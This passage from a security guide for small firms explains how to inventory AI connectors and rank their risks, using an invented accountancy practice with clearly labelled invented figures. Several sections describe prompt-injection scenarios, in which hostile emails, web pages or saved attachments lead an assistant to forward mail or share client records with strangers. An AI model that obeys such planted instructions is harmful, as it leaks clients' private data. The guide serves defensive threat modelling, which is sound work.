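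PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed the 487 connectors in Claude's directory and judged that 189 contain tools that very probably call a second AI service. Most of these tools generate content, search by meaning, or summarise documents. The count is an informed estimate, because PromptArmor assessed what each tool is for and did not report measuring any traffic. PromptArmor put only 386 of the 7,517 individual tools, about 5%, in this category, so a firm could use many of the 189 connectors without sending data to a second model. For example, five of the 20 tools in the connector for Box, a file storage company, use Box's own AI features.

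Zoom already holds the recordings, but a request to search them can give it new information. The assistant writes the request from everything in its context, which may include a client's name from the mailbox or a figure from the accounts. The firm's agreement with Anthropic does not govern what Zoom's suppliers do with that text, how long they keep it or in which country they process it. A supplier can also replace the model behind a tool without any visible change to the connector.

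The second model creates a security problem as well as a privacy one. If it summarises a document that contains hidden instructions, it may follow them, and the first model then receives a distorted summary but not the original text.

### What MCP leaves to developers

MCP leaves many security decisions to developers. Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version, and Akamai found that each security feature worked very differently across servers. A supplier's claim to support MCP therefore indicates compatibility but is almost no evidence of safety.

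Software can fail to enforce even a clear rule. Servers must reject tokens issued for any other server, but according to one of the October advisories for the official TypeScript kit, servers built with the affected versions accepted them. KIberblick reports that this is one of the flaws for which the developer has to change a setting as well as update the kit. A customer cannot easily check whether the developer has done so.

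The AI tool's developer has to decide how much to trust text from connectors. Hu and colleagues argue that a server should be free to describe its own tools, but that a description should never count as permission to send data from one server to another. They suggest that the AI tool should check such transfers itself or ask the user to confirm them, but they tested neither control. Jia and colleagues say that stricter checks on what the model passes to a tool make the agent less useful. For example, a tool that drafts replies to customers has to receive the correspondence.

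## Finding and drawing the connections in a small firm

A small firm has to find out which connections it has before it can judge how well a supplier has handled any of this. Few organisations seem to keep track. Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth grants, reports in an article for The Hacker News that 80% of security leaders consider unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor them at scale and another 33% do it by hand. The article gives no sample size. Small firms seldom employ a security leader who could answer such a survey, so their figures may well be worse.

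A small firm can fit all its connections on one page, and it needs that page before it can do anything else. Material dismisses spreadsheets as a way of responding to threats. That is fair for a company with thousands of grants, and no spreadsheet will show that someone is using a stolen token.

From here on, the example is an invented accountancy practice with 25 staff. It uses Google Workspace, and its office manager also looks after the computers. The manager knows of one AI tool, a chat assistant that the practice pays for.

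### Eight places to look

| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App list in Google Workspace or Microsoft Entra | Applications with OAuth grants on staff accounts, and their scopes | API keys, database passwords, browser extensions, agents that read local folders |
| Each AI tool's admin page | Connectors that staff may use, and often what each can do | Employees' personal accounts with the same supplier |
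| Settings files on laptops | Local MCP servers, and often their passwords | Agents that open files directly with the user's rights |
| Database accounts | Logins that a connector could be using | Which program is behind a login that several programs share |
| Automation platforms | Tasks that run unattended, and the accounts linked to them | Tasks in employees' own accounts |
| Browser extensions | Tools that read the page on screen | Browsers on home computers |
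| Card statements | Paid subscriptions, including forgotten ones | Free plans, and AI features inside other software |
| A short staff survey | Free tools, personal accounts, tools on phones | Whatever people forget or prefer not to mention |

### Grants on work accounts

The app list is the best place to begin, because it covers every employee without anyone having to check individual laptops. In Google's Admin console, it is under Security > Access and data control > API controls > Manage App Access. According to Google, this opens the list of configured apps, for which an administrator has already chosen a setting. By default, employees can sign in to any third-party app, so in a firm that has never configured any, this list could be empty while staff have dozens connected. Those apps are under Accessed apps, where View list shows how many people use each one and which Google services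 it requests. The manager may have to ask staff who those people are.

Details of a new grant typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear, so the manager should check again two days later. The "Download list" option saves everything to a file, including the scopes. Each app's page shows its client ID, which the manager can compare with the identifiers that suppliers publish after a breach, as Vercel did for Context.ai.

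It is best to change nothing yet. If the manager sets Gmail to Restricted, any apps using it that the firm hasn't marked as trusted will stop working and lose their tokens, perhaps before anyone has asked what they do. Domain-wide delegation, which Google documents separately, lets an application act for any user without asking that user, so it needs its own check.

For Microsoft 365, the administrator opens the Microsoft Entra admin center, goes to Entra ID > Enterprise apps > All applications, chooses an application and selects Permissions. According to Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications*, the Admin consent tab lists permissions for the whole organisation, and the User consent tab lists those for particular people. An administrator can revoke organisation-wide permissions there, but has to use PowerShell or Microsoft's programming interface to revoke permissions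 an employee has granted. A small firm will probably need its IT provider to do this. Exchange and Teams have their own permission systems, which the administrator has to check separately.

Microsoft has tightened its default rules on which apps employees can approve. Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025) quotes a notice that employees can no longer approve third-party apps that read files and sites, unless the firm had already set its own rules. itelio, an IT company, reposted a similar notice about apps that read Exchange data. Both notices concern new approvals, so apps approved earlier may still have access. According to Microsoft, the firm's current rule is under Entra ID > Enterprise apps > Consent and permissions > User consent settings.

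### The AI tools' own admin pages

ChatGPT Business lists its connectors in Admin Console > Plugins. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* states that apps are on by default in this plan, while new apps are generally off in the Enterprise plan. A small firm that has never opened the Plugins page may therefore have more connectors available than a large one. For many apps, the page also shows which actions can read or write and whether new actions are enabled automatically. The manager should note that last setting, because connectors often gain actions after approval.

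On Claude's Team plan, the page is Organization settings > Connectors. Anthropic says that enabling a connector there normally gives the connector no data, because each employee must still sign in to the service. The page therefore shows what staff may connect, and the manager needs Google's list to see what they have connected. The two exceptions are connectors that an owner can authorise once for everybody, and custom connectors with a shared credential, which can reach whatever that credential can reach, regardless of who is asking.

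Each connector's Tools tab separates read-only tools from those that write or delete. If the tab is empty, the administrator has to connect an account to see the tools, which creates one more connection to record or remove.

Links from personal accounts are harder to find. If an employee links a personal ChatGPT account to the work mailbox, Google's list should show an app from OpenAI, but the manager may not be able to tell it from the firm's own ChatGPT connection. OpenAI and Anthropic can block links from personal accounts, but only for customers on their Enterprise plans.

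Firms that use Microsoft 365 Copilot should also check Agents > All Agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center, which lists the data sources and actions of custom agents. Older guides may direct them to Entra, but Microsoft's *MC1275311* announced that Entra would no longer include the agent list from 1 May 2026. Written instructions for these menus go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's app directory on 9 July.

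### Laptops, databases and people

MCP servers on a laptop do not appear in Google's list. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* says that, by default, anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server. The Claude Desktop app's settings file is under Settings > Developer > Edit Config, according to UC San Diego's *Claude Desktop*. Anthropic also offers desktop extensions, which install local servers with one click, so the manager should check Settings > Extensions too.

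Claude Code stores its server settings in .claude.json in the user's home folder and in .mcp.json files in individual projects. The command `claude mcp list` prints the servers, but a new server belongs to one project by default, so the manager has to run the command in each project folder. Anthropic notes that connectors an employee added on the Claude website also load in the command-line version when the employee signs in with the same account. A coding agent can therefore have access to an employee's mail even if nobody set up that access on the laptop. If one of the settings files contains a password, the manager should write down where the password is but not copy it.

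Agent Scan, a scanner from the security company Snyk, looks for the settings of 13 AI tools, including Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. To read a local server's tool descriptions, the scanner starts the server by running the command in the settings file. It prompts for approval before running each command, and the manager should decline any that look unfamiliar. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk.

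Whoever manages the databases can list the accounts that can log in and name the program that uses each one. An account that nobody can explain may belong to a connector. Automation platforms need the same check, particularly for tasks that a former employee set up.

The staff survey can be four questions long:

- Which AI tools did you use for work in the past month, including free ones and ones on your phone?
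- Which of them did you link to mail, files, a calendar or another system?
- Does anything join your meetings, or run when you are away from your desk?
- Which of these would you miss if it stopped working tomorrow?

People will probably answer more openly if the manager first promises that nobody will get into trouble. Comparing grants with card charges also helps. An AI tool with a grant but no charge is probably being used through a free or personal account. A charge with no grant suggests a tool that works through uploads, local files or a password.

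### What to write down

The manager keeps one record per connection. This is the record for a meeting note-taker that the manager found in Google's list:

| Field | Entry for the note-taker |
|---|---|
| Owner | The partner who approved it |
| Data | That partner's mail, calendar and drive |
| Who can write to it | Anyone who can send the partner an email or invitation; guests in meetings |
| Scopes | Full access to mail, calendar and drive |
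| Credential and expiry | Refresh token at the supplier; no end date |
| Exits | Mails notes to everyone in the meeting; the scopes also allow other mail and file sharing |
| Supplier | The note-taker's maker, and any company that stores its tokens |
| Last review | Never |

If all 25 employees have linked their mailboxes to the same assistant, one record with a list of users is enough. OWASP's 2015 *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* recommends grouping similar entry points to keep the work manageable. The record should describe the most powerful account in the group, because the same application can reach far more through a partner's account than through a trainee's.

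### The practice's seven connections

The search found four AI tools with seven connections between them:

| Connection | Where the credential is | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant to mail | With the supplier, one grant per employee | Google's app list |
| Chat assistant to shared drive | With the supplier, one grant per employee | Google's app list |
| Chat assistant to customer records | With the supplier, one grant per employee | The assistant's admin page |
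| Chat assistant to the web | None needed | The assistant's admin page |
| Note-taker to a partner's whole account | With the supplier | Google's app list |
| Desktop agent to client folders | None of its own; it has the user's rights | Staff survey |
| Reporting assistant to billing database | Password in a settings file on a laptop | Settings file |

The manager can now draw the connections as a directed graph, in which each arrow shows which way text or data can move. An asterisk marks private data.

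```text
WHO CAN WRITE        SOURCE                  AI TOOL               EXIT

anyone          -->  mail *             -->  chat assistant   -->  send mail
clients         -->  shared drive *     -->  chat assistant   -->  share a file
clients         -->  customer records * -->  chat assistant   -->  fetch a page
site owners     -->  web pages          -->  chat assistant

anyone          -->  calendar *         -->  note-taker       -->  mail the notes
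meeting guests  -->  meeting audio *    -->  note-taker

clients         -->  client folders *   -->  desktop agent    -->  fetch a page

staff only      -->  billing database * -->  reporting assistant   (no exit)
```

The rows for each AI tool belong together, so the chat assistant can use any of its three exits after reading any of its sources. Clients can write to the customer records because they edit their own profiles online. The note-taker has permission to read the partner's mail and files, but the graph shows only what its model reads in normal use.

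Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a more detailed graph. They label each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and use some arrows to mark where a defence could interrupt the attack. The simpler version is enough to find dangerous combinations, and the manager can draw it on paper.

### Counting the combinations

On the graph, Willison's three conditions for data theft become an untrusted source, a private source and an exit. A short procedure lists every combination:

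```text
for each AI tool:
    U = sources it reads that outsiders can write to
    P = sources it reads that hold private data
    E = exits it can use
    for each u in U, each p in P, each e in E:
        print tool, u, p, e
```

The number of lines for each tool is the product of the three set sizes:

| AI tool | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Exits | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
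| Chat assistant | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Note-taker | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Desktop agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the chat assistant's 36 lines is "web pages, customer records, send mail". In that attack, text on a web page gets the assistant to look up clients and email their details to a stranger. Another line is "mail, mail, send mail", in which a hostile email gets the assistant to forward other messages from the same inbox.

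The count is useful for comparing arrangements. Disconnecting the mailbox, for example, would remove an untrusted source, a private source and an exit, leaving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The count is not a probability. It is calculated as if the model follows every hidden instruction, and it includes exits that need approval on the same basis as those that don't.

If staff need all four connections, the practice can divide them between two assistants. An assistant with mail and the web has two untrusted sources, one private source and two exits, which makes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 combinations. An assistant with the drive and customer records has two untrusted sources, two private sources and one exit (sharing a file), which makes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The total falls from 36 to 8, because each of the other 28 combinations needed connections that are now in different assistants. For instance, text on a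 web page can no longer reach the customer records, because the assistant that reads web pages cannot open them.

In Claude, users can switch connectors on and off for each conversation, but Anthropic also says that Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation without the user naming it. Keeping connectors separate by using two accounts, each with only its own connectors, is therefore safer than relying on staff to remember to switch connectors off.

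### How a saved attachment joins the halves again

Saving mail attachments to the shared drive, a common office habit, can undo part of this. When an accountant does so, the drive assistant reads text from a stranger's email. Instructions in the attachment could then get the assistant to collect customer records and share them in a file with the attacker. The count of 8 does not include this attack because the drive assistant has no connection to mail.

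The manager can include it by drawing an arrow from mail to the drive and adding a step before the combinations are printed:

```text
repeat until nothing new appears:
    for each arrow from source A to source B:
        for each AI tool that reads B but not A:
            add to U every outsider's route into A, marked "through B"
```

The drive assistant now has three untrusted sources, so its combinations rise from 4 to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the total rises from 8 to 10. This small increase matters a great deal because it changes who can attack. Previously only clients could put text in front of the drive assistant, but now a stranger who knows the firm's email address can do it if someone saves the attachment they send.

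AI tools also create such arrows. The note-taker mails its notes to staff, so something a guest said in a meeting can end up in a mailbox that the mail assistant reads. Synchronised folders and automation platforms do the same, often without anyone noticing. Each extra arrow can add to the 10 combinations.

### Token and software paths

Every combination so far begins with hostile text. To cover stolen tokens and flaws in connectors as well, the manager needs two more lists:

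```text
for each credential:
    list everyone who stores a copy, and everything it opens
for each connector:
    list who wrote it, where it runs, and everything it can reach from there
```

These lists show risks to the practice that counting combinations misses. Anyone who copies the reporting assistant's settings file may be able to read the billing database, even though the assistant has no combinations. The note-taker has only four, but its supplier holds a token for everything in a partner's account.

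Splitting the chat assistant in two does not help here, because it removes none of the existing grants. If all 25 employees have connected mail, the drive and customer records, the supplier may hold up to 75 grants. If the two assistants come from different suppliers, two companies hold the practice's tokens instead of one.

The desktop agent has one combination because it works on the client folders. But its program runs with the user's rights, so a flaw in it could expose the rest of the laptop. The manager should add its version number to the record. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that different parts of an AI tool need different checks. Comparing a version number with a list of known flaws works for established software, but finding a new flaw in a connector means analysing its code or tool descriptions, and some of an agent's weaknesses appear only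 when someone interacts with it. An office manager can realistically do the version check and ask the supplier about the rest.

### Checking the map against published threat lists

A firm can check its map against published lists of threats to find what it has left out. STRIDE is a general checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), released in December 2025, links its entries to real incidents, such as EchoLeak for "agent goal hijack". *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems, each of which someone has carried out in a laboratory or in practice.

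The table places four events at the practice in each list, using the matches that Shen and colleagues give for STRIDE:

| Event | Where it is on the map | STRIDE | OWASP agentic list | MCP-38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the chat assistant send out client data | Source, private data and exit | Information disclosure | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
| A thief copies the note-taker's token | Credential list | Spoofing, information disclosure | Identity and privilege abuse | Token theft |
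| A flaw in a connector runs an attacker's command | Connector list | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Unexpected code execution | Command injection |
| An accountant approves a harmful action out of habit | Nowhere | Elevation of privilege | Human-agent trust exploitation | Approval fatigue |

STRIDE is probably the most useful of the three for a small firm. Six questions about each of seven connections make 42, which the manager and the IT provider could discuss in an afternoon. Some of the questions cover risks the combinations leave out, such as whether an assistant could change a client's bank details (tampering) and whether any log would show who asked for the change (repudiation).

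Going through MCP-38 for every connection would mean 266 checks, many of them for developers, such as whether a server signs its tool descriptions. The list also covers only MCP, so a browser extension or an automation that uses another method would need a different list. Its categories overlap too. An invoice with hidden instructions fits both poisoned resource content and indirect prompt injection, which Shen and colleagues put in different categories, although each category is supposed to have its own kind of remedy. The list is more useful for questioning a supplier than for finding the firm's connections, because the manager can't learn from any of these lists that a partner has installed a note-taker.

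### When to draw a new map

The practice needs to revise its map when one of these things happens:

- Someone connects an AI tool to a new source, or an existing connector gains an action that writes or sends.
- Outsiders get a new way to write to a source, such as an upload page or a public mailbox.
- A person, an automatic rule or an AI tool starts copying data from one source to another.
- The owner of a connection leaves, or receives wider access to the firm's data.
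- A supplier reports a breach, changes hands or starts using another company to store tokens.

OWASP's cheat sheet advises judging a change by its kind. Another page of a familiar type adds little risk to a website, but a new interface or a change to access rights calls for a fuller assessment. By the same reasoning, connecting a new employee's mailbox to the chat assistant only adds one token and one name to an existing record. An upload page that saves strangers' files to the shared drive needs a fuller assessment because it adds a new arrow to the diagram, even though no AI tool has changed.

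The manager will not hear about all these changes, so the practice should also repeat the Google and laptop checks on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a quarter.

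## Deciding which connections to deal with first

The practice has now mapped its seven connections, but the office manager has perhaps a day a month for security, so some will have to wait. The manager could start with the connector that has the worst known flaw, since the software industry already has a standard score for flaws.

### What CVSS leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD scores only the innate traits of a flaw, and each organisation has to fill in the CVSS metrics for its own circumstances. If a supplier announces a flaw without details, NVD scores it as the worst case and may give it a 10, so a high score sometimes reflects missing information.

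A more basic problem is that CVSS scores only flaws. The note-taker may have none, in which case its connection has no CVSS score, even though its supplier holds a token that opens a partner's mail, calendar and drive. A connector on a test machine with no data could have a flaw rated 9 and matter very little.

The score can also be published too late to help. Microsoft had already fixed all three flaws when Cato published ReLeak on 3 December, but Infosecurity Magazine found that only the code sandbox flaw had a public record, with a score of 8.6. The other two had reserved catalogue numbers but no published details.

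### Expected yearly loss

Ranking connections requires an estimate of how much each one is likely to cost the firm. For each of the three ways a connection can fail (content, credential and software), the manager estimates three things: the number of attempts per year (a), the chance that one attempt succeeds (p) and the loss if it does (l). The expected yearly loss is the sum of the three products:

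L = (a × p × l) for content + (a × p × l) for the credential + (a × p × l) for software

This is close to the damage-effort ratio, but the result is in pounds, so the manager can compare it with the cost of an hour's work.

For content, an attempt is a piece of hostile text that reaches the AI tool. For a credential, it is a serious attack on whoever stores it. For software, it is an effort to exploit a flaw or slip in a harmful update. The loss includes staff time, diverted payments, the cost of telling clients, and any clients who leave.

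The chat assistant needs one extra rule, because hostile text that arrives through one connection can cause the assistant to misuse the others. The manager counts a content attack under the connection that brought the text in, but sets the loss according to everything the assistant can reach. The loss from a content attack is therefore £20,000 for each of its four connections. The loss from a stolen credential covers only what that credential gives access to.

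All the figures in this table are invented:

| Connection | Content | Credential | Software | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker to a partner's account | 5 × 0.1% × £4,000 = £20 | 1 × 3% × £40,000 = £1,200 | 1 × 0.5% × £40,000 = £200 | £1,420 | £710 to £2,840 |
| Chat assistant to mail | 20 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £400 | 1 × 0.5% × £40,000 = £200 | 1 × 0.1% × £40,000 = £40 | £640 | £320 to £1,280 |
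| Desktop agent to client folders | 4 × 0.5% × £10,000 = £200 | None of its own | 1 × 0.5% × £20,000 = £100 | £300 | £150 to £600 |
| Chat assistant to the web | 10 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £200 | None needed | Not estimated | £200 | £100 to £400 |
| Chat assistant to shared drive | 2 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £40 | 1 × 0.5% × £20,000 = £100 | 1 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £20 | £160 | £80 to £320 |
| Reporting assistant to billing database | No outside text | 1 × 0.5% × £20,000 = £100 | 1 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £20 | £120 | £60 to £240 |
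| Chat assistant to customer records | 2 × 0.1% × £20,000 = £40 | 1 × 0.5% × £10,000 = £50 | 1 × 0.1% × £10,000 = £10 | £100 | £50 to £200 |

The note-taker comes first even though hostile text can do little through it. Almost all its expected loss comes from the chance that its supplier loses the token, because the manager assumed that this small supplier is six times as likely to lose tokens as the large company that supplies the chat assistant.

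### Which ranks hold

The range in the last column shows how the total changes if the manager has misjudged one kind of input by a factor of two. For example, halving the loss in all three parts halves the total. So two connections keep their order under such an error if one total is more than twice the other.

The note-taker's total is 2.2 times the mail connection's, which is 2.1 times the desktop agent's, so doubling or halving any one estimate would not change the top two places. Among the other five connections, each total is at most 1.5 times the next. Doubling the web connection's estimate would move it above the desktop agent, and halving the desktop agent's would drop it below the shared drive. The manager should treat these five as roughly equal.

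Errors can also combine. If the note-taker's total is double what it should be and the mail connection's is half what it should be, the two swap places, but the note-taker still ranks above the other five. If all three inputs for a connection are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, its total is wrong by a factor of eight, which is enough to change any connection's place in the table.

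### Loss avoided per hour

The connection with the largest expected loss is not always the best place to spend the next hour. The manager should list possible jobs, estimate the loss each would avoid, and divide by the hours it takes. These figures are invented too:

| Job | Hours | Yearly loss avoided | Avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the note-taker's access to the calendar alone | 2 | £1,260 | £630 |
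| Make the chat assistant ask before it sends mail or shares a file | 1 | £340 | £340 |
| Move the billing password out of the settings file | 0.5 | £80 | £160 |
| Limit the desktop agent to one client's folder at a time | 3 | £150 | £50 |
| Split the chat assistant in two | 10 | £340 | £34 |

The billing database ranks sixth by expected loss, but the work on it comes third because it takes only half an hour. Splitting the chat assistant would avoid four times as much loss, but it comes last because the manager would have to change the set-up for 25 people.

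Savings overlap, so the manager has to recalculate after each job. The table assumes that approval and splitting would each halve the chat assistant's content losses, which total £680. Once approval has cut them to £340, splitting the assistant avoids only another £170, or £17 per hour.

### A decision tree for firms that cannot estimate

Many managers will have no idea whether to write 0.1% or 3%. Four yes-or-no questions about each connection give a rougher answer:

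```text
1. Would clients be harmed if data within this AI tool's reach
   leaked or changed?
      no  -> next quarterly review
      yes -> question 2

2. Can outsiders write to this source?
      no  -> question 4
      yes -> question 3

3. Can the AI tool send or delete anything without approval?
      no  -> question 4
      yes -> does a supplier hold a token for this connection?
                yes -> this week
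                no  -> this month

4. Does a supplier hold a token for this connection?
      yes -> this month
      no  -> next quarterly review
```

A connection goes into the "this week" group if it is exposed to both hostile text and the theft of a supplier's tokens. At the practice, this group contains the note-taker and the chat assistant's connections to mail, the shared drive and customer records. The web connection and the desktop agent go into "this month", and the reporting assistant is left for the quarterly review.

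Four connections in one group is a lot for a manager who has one day a month for this work. If the manager starts with those that strangers can write to, not just clients, mail and the note-taker come first, as they did with the formula. The tree does worse with the billing password, which it leaves for months because it doesn't account for how long a job takes. Any job of half an hour or less is probably worth doing at once, wherever the tree places it.

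### How the tree compares with SSVC

Security teams already use decision trees to prioritize software flaws. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a method that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created with the agency in 2019. In CISA's version, the decision depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, how much essential work depends on the software, and what harm people could suffer. CISA combines the last two factors into one rating, so the tree has 36 branches, each leading to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

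Evidence of real attacks strongly affects which flaws should be dealt with first. For a flaw that gives an attacker total control, can be exploited automatically and is of medium importance to the organisation's work and to public well-being, CISA's (2022) decision tree gives Track if there is no known exploit, Track* if someone has published a working method, and Act if attackers are exploiting the flaw.

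The US government has since moved further from severity scores. In June 2026, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to prioritize software updates by four factors: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. They must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check for intruders, while the least dangerous can sometimes wait for the system's next major upgrade.

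A small firm can use part of this, because CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE number, as its order *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. If the desktop agent's version has a catalogued flaw, the IT provider can look up those answers. The tree above has no equivalent question. But the note-taker's broad token has no CVE number, so CISA publishes nothing about it.

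Greene, whom Arghire quotes on the order, raises the related objection that SSVC rates the damage to one component but doesn't account for whether that component is on a path to greater privileges. This gap also matters for AI tools, whose connections are often dangerous only in combination.

SSVC's questions have no "unknown" option, so CISA's analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events. A small firm rarely has that history, so it should count "don't know" as "yes" until somebody has checked.

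### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Firms that want something between a formula and four questions often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified four problems with these grids:

- They have poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.
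- They make ranking errors, giving a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.
- Their categories are a poor basis for dividing money or time between remedies.
- Their inputs are ambiguous, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

The ranking errors come from the shape of the grid. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if risk is likelihood times severity, points of equal risk form a curve, but the cells have straight sides. Cox proved that only one colour scheme lets a three-colour, three-by-three matrix meet some basic consistency rules: green for the lowest row and column, red for the top corner and yellow for the rest.

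Even this matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and each has three equal bands. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.3 is green, and the product of the two is 0.285. A risk with 0.35 on both scales is yellow, although its product is about 0.12, less than half as large.

Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless", giving worse results than random choice, when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI connections may well follow this pattern, which is a good reason not to use a matrix for them. Hostile text could arrive often and usually achieve nothing, while a supplier may lose its tokens once in many years and expose a whole account.

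The formula avoids the errors that come from sorting numbers into bands, but its inputs can still be ambiguous. Two managers could honestly disagree about the note-taker's 3% by a factor of ten. The decision tree's inputs are less ambiguous, since anyone can check whether a supplier holds a token, but it ranks connections only coarsely and doesn't show how many hours a job deserves.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods based on attack trees, which break an attack into steps. This would suit an organisation with the data to estimate each step, but a 25-person practice would mostly be guessing at more numbers.

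Glen Alleman pointed out another weakness of the formula in a comment on the Eight to Late article. Likelihood and impact are ranges of possible values, so multiplying a single number for each hides their spread. Multiplying their averages is also correct only if the two are unrelated. For ranking seven connections, this is probably a smaller problem than not knowing the averages.

### Demonstrations and known victims

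The inputs are invented, so they need to be checked against what has happened to real firms. The next table groups the main incidents and findings of 2025 and 2026 by known victims.

| Incident or finding | Way of failing | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Credential | More than 700 organisations potentially affected |
| Klue | Credential | More than a dozen confirmed |
| Composio | Credential | 5,013 GitHub and Gmail connections, and a handful of others |
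| Context.ai and Vercel | Credential | Vercel and a limited group of its customers |
| Mittwald | Software | 56 customer projects |
| postmark-mcp | Software | No count; about 1,500 downloads a week |
| GhostApproval, SneakPeek and EMBRACE | Software | None known; research findings |
| EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak | Content | None known; research demonstrations |
| AgentFlayer, GeminiJack and ShadowLeak | Content | None known; research demonstrations |
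| Supabase | Content | None known; demonstrated on a hypothetical business |
| Hostile text on public websites | Content | Real attempts, but no confirmed loss |

Every victim count in the table comes from an incident involving a stolen credential or a software flaw. Researchers carried out the injection attacks that got furthest.

One reading is that security companies have ranked prompt injection too high. It makes a striking demonstration, and many of the companies that publish these findings also sell protection. A thief with a working token doesn't need to trick a model. On this reading, a small firm should deal first with the suppliers that hold its tokens.

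The other reading is that injection has victims and nobody has noticed. An injection may leave no trace in a firm's own logs, whereas a token theft is easier to discover because one supplier can investigate it and warn all its customers. Criminals are also taking more interest in injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

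Poor detection probably does not explain the whole gap. Thieves who steal data for ransom have to tell their victims about the theft, however they got in, and no such case seems to have been traced to a hidden instruction. Fraud would be harder to spot, because if an assistant gave the bookkeeper an attacker's bank details, the firm would probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

The manager can test how much the choice between these readings matters by changing the chance of a successful injection in every row of the invented table:

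| Connection | Injection a tenth as likely | As estimated | Injection ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | £1,402 | £1,420 | £1,600 |
| Chat assistant to mail | £280 | £640 | £4,240 |
| Desktop agent | £120 | £300 | £2,100 |
| Chat assistant to the web | £20 | £200 | £2,000 |
| Chat assistant to shared drive | £124 | £160 | £520 |
| Reporting assistant | £120 | £120 | £120 |
| Chat assistant to customer records | £64 | £100 | £460 |

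The mail connection ranks first or second in every column because it is exposed to both hostile text and token theft. It overtakes the note-taker once injection is about three times as likely as the manager assumed. The web connection's rank changes the most between columns, from last to third. With these figures, the manager can start on mail without deciding which reading is right.

The note-taker's ranking is less certain than the earlier test suggested. If its supplier has a 10% chance of a break-in each year and the thief uses every customer's token, the expected annual loss from the credential is £4,000. But at Composio, the attacker reached only about 0.3% of active connections. At that rate the expected loss is £12, and the note-taker falls to third place, behind mail and the desktop agent. The share of connections reached varies between breaches by far more than a factor of two,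 and the manager cannot know the share beforehand.

### AI connections among a small firm's other risks

In the UK breaches survey, DSIT and the Home Office found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 19% had suffered a negative outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files, so about 8% of all businesses were harmed. By comparison, the inputs in the invented table imply about 12 successful attacks a year for every hundred practices, from seven AI connections alone, so they are probably too high unless firms are missing many incidents.

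DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* says that the survey may systematically underestimate the real level of breaches and attacks, because organisations can report only what they have detected. In the survey, 42% of micro businesses, 46% of small ones and 65% of medium ones reported a breach or attack. The survey suggests that weaker monitoring in smaller firms may explain part of the difference.

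The invented losses also look high. Among micro and small businesses whose worst breach had a negative outcome, the median cost was £560, and only 5% put it above £14,440. An accountancy practice may have more to lose than most, since it holds its clients' financial records. The survey no longer publishes the mean cost because very expensive incidents are rare and hard to measure. A small firm therefore cannot simply look up the mean, which it needs to calculate an expected loss.

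If every loss in the table is too high by the same factor, the ranking stays the same, but the manager should stop earlier in the list. If all the losses were divided by five, the note-taker job would still be worth £126 per hour, but splitting the chat assistant would be worth about £7 per hour, which is less than the manager's pay.

Other security work may be more valuable than either. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 26% of them, by using stolen or guessed credentials in 13% and by phishing in 9%. The summary does not list prompt injection as a way in, but the data run from October 2024 to November 2025 and so miss most of the past year's growth in AI agents.

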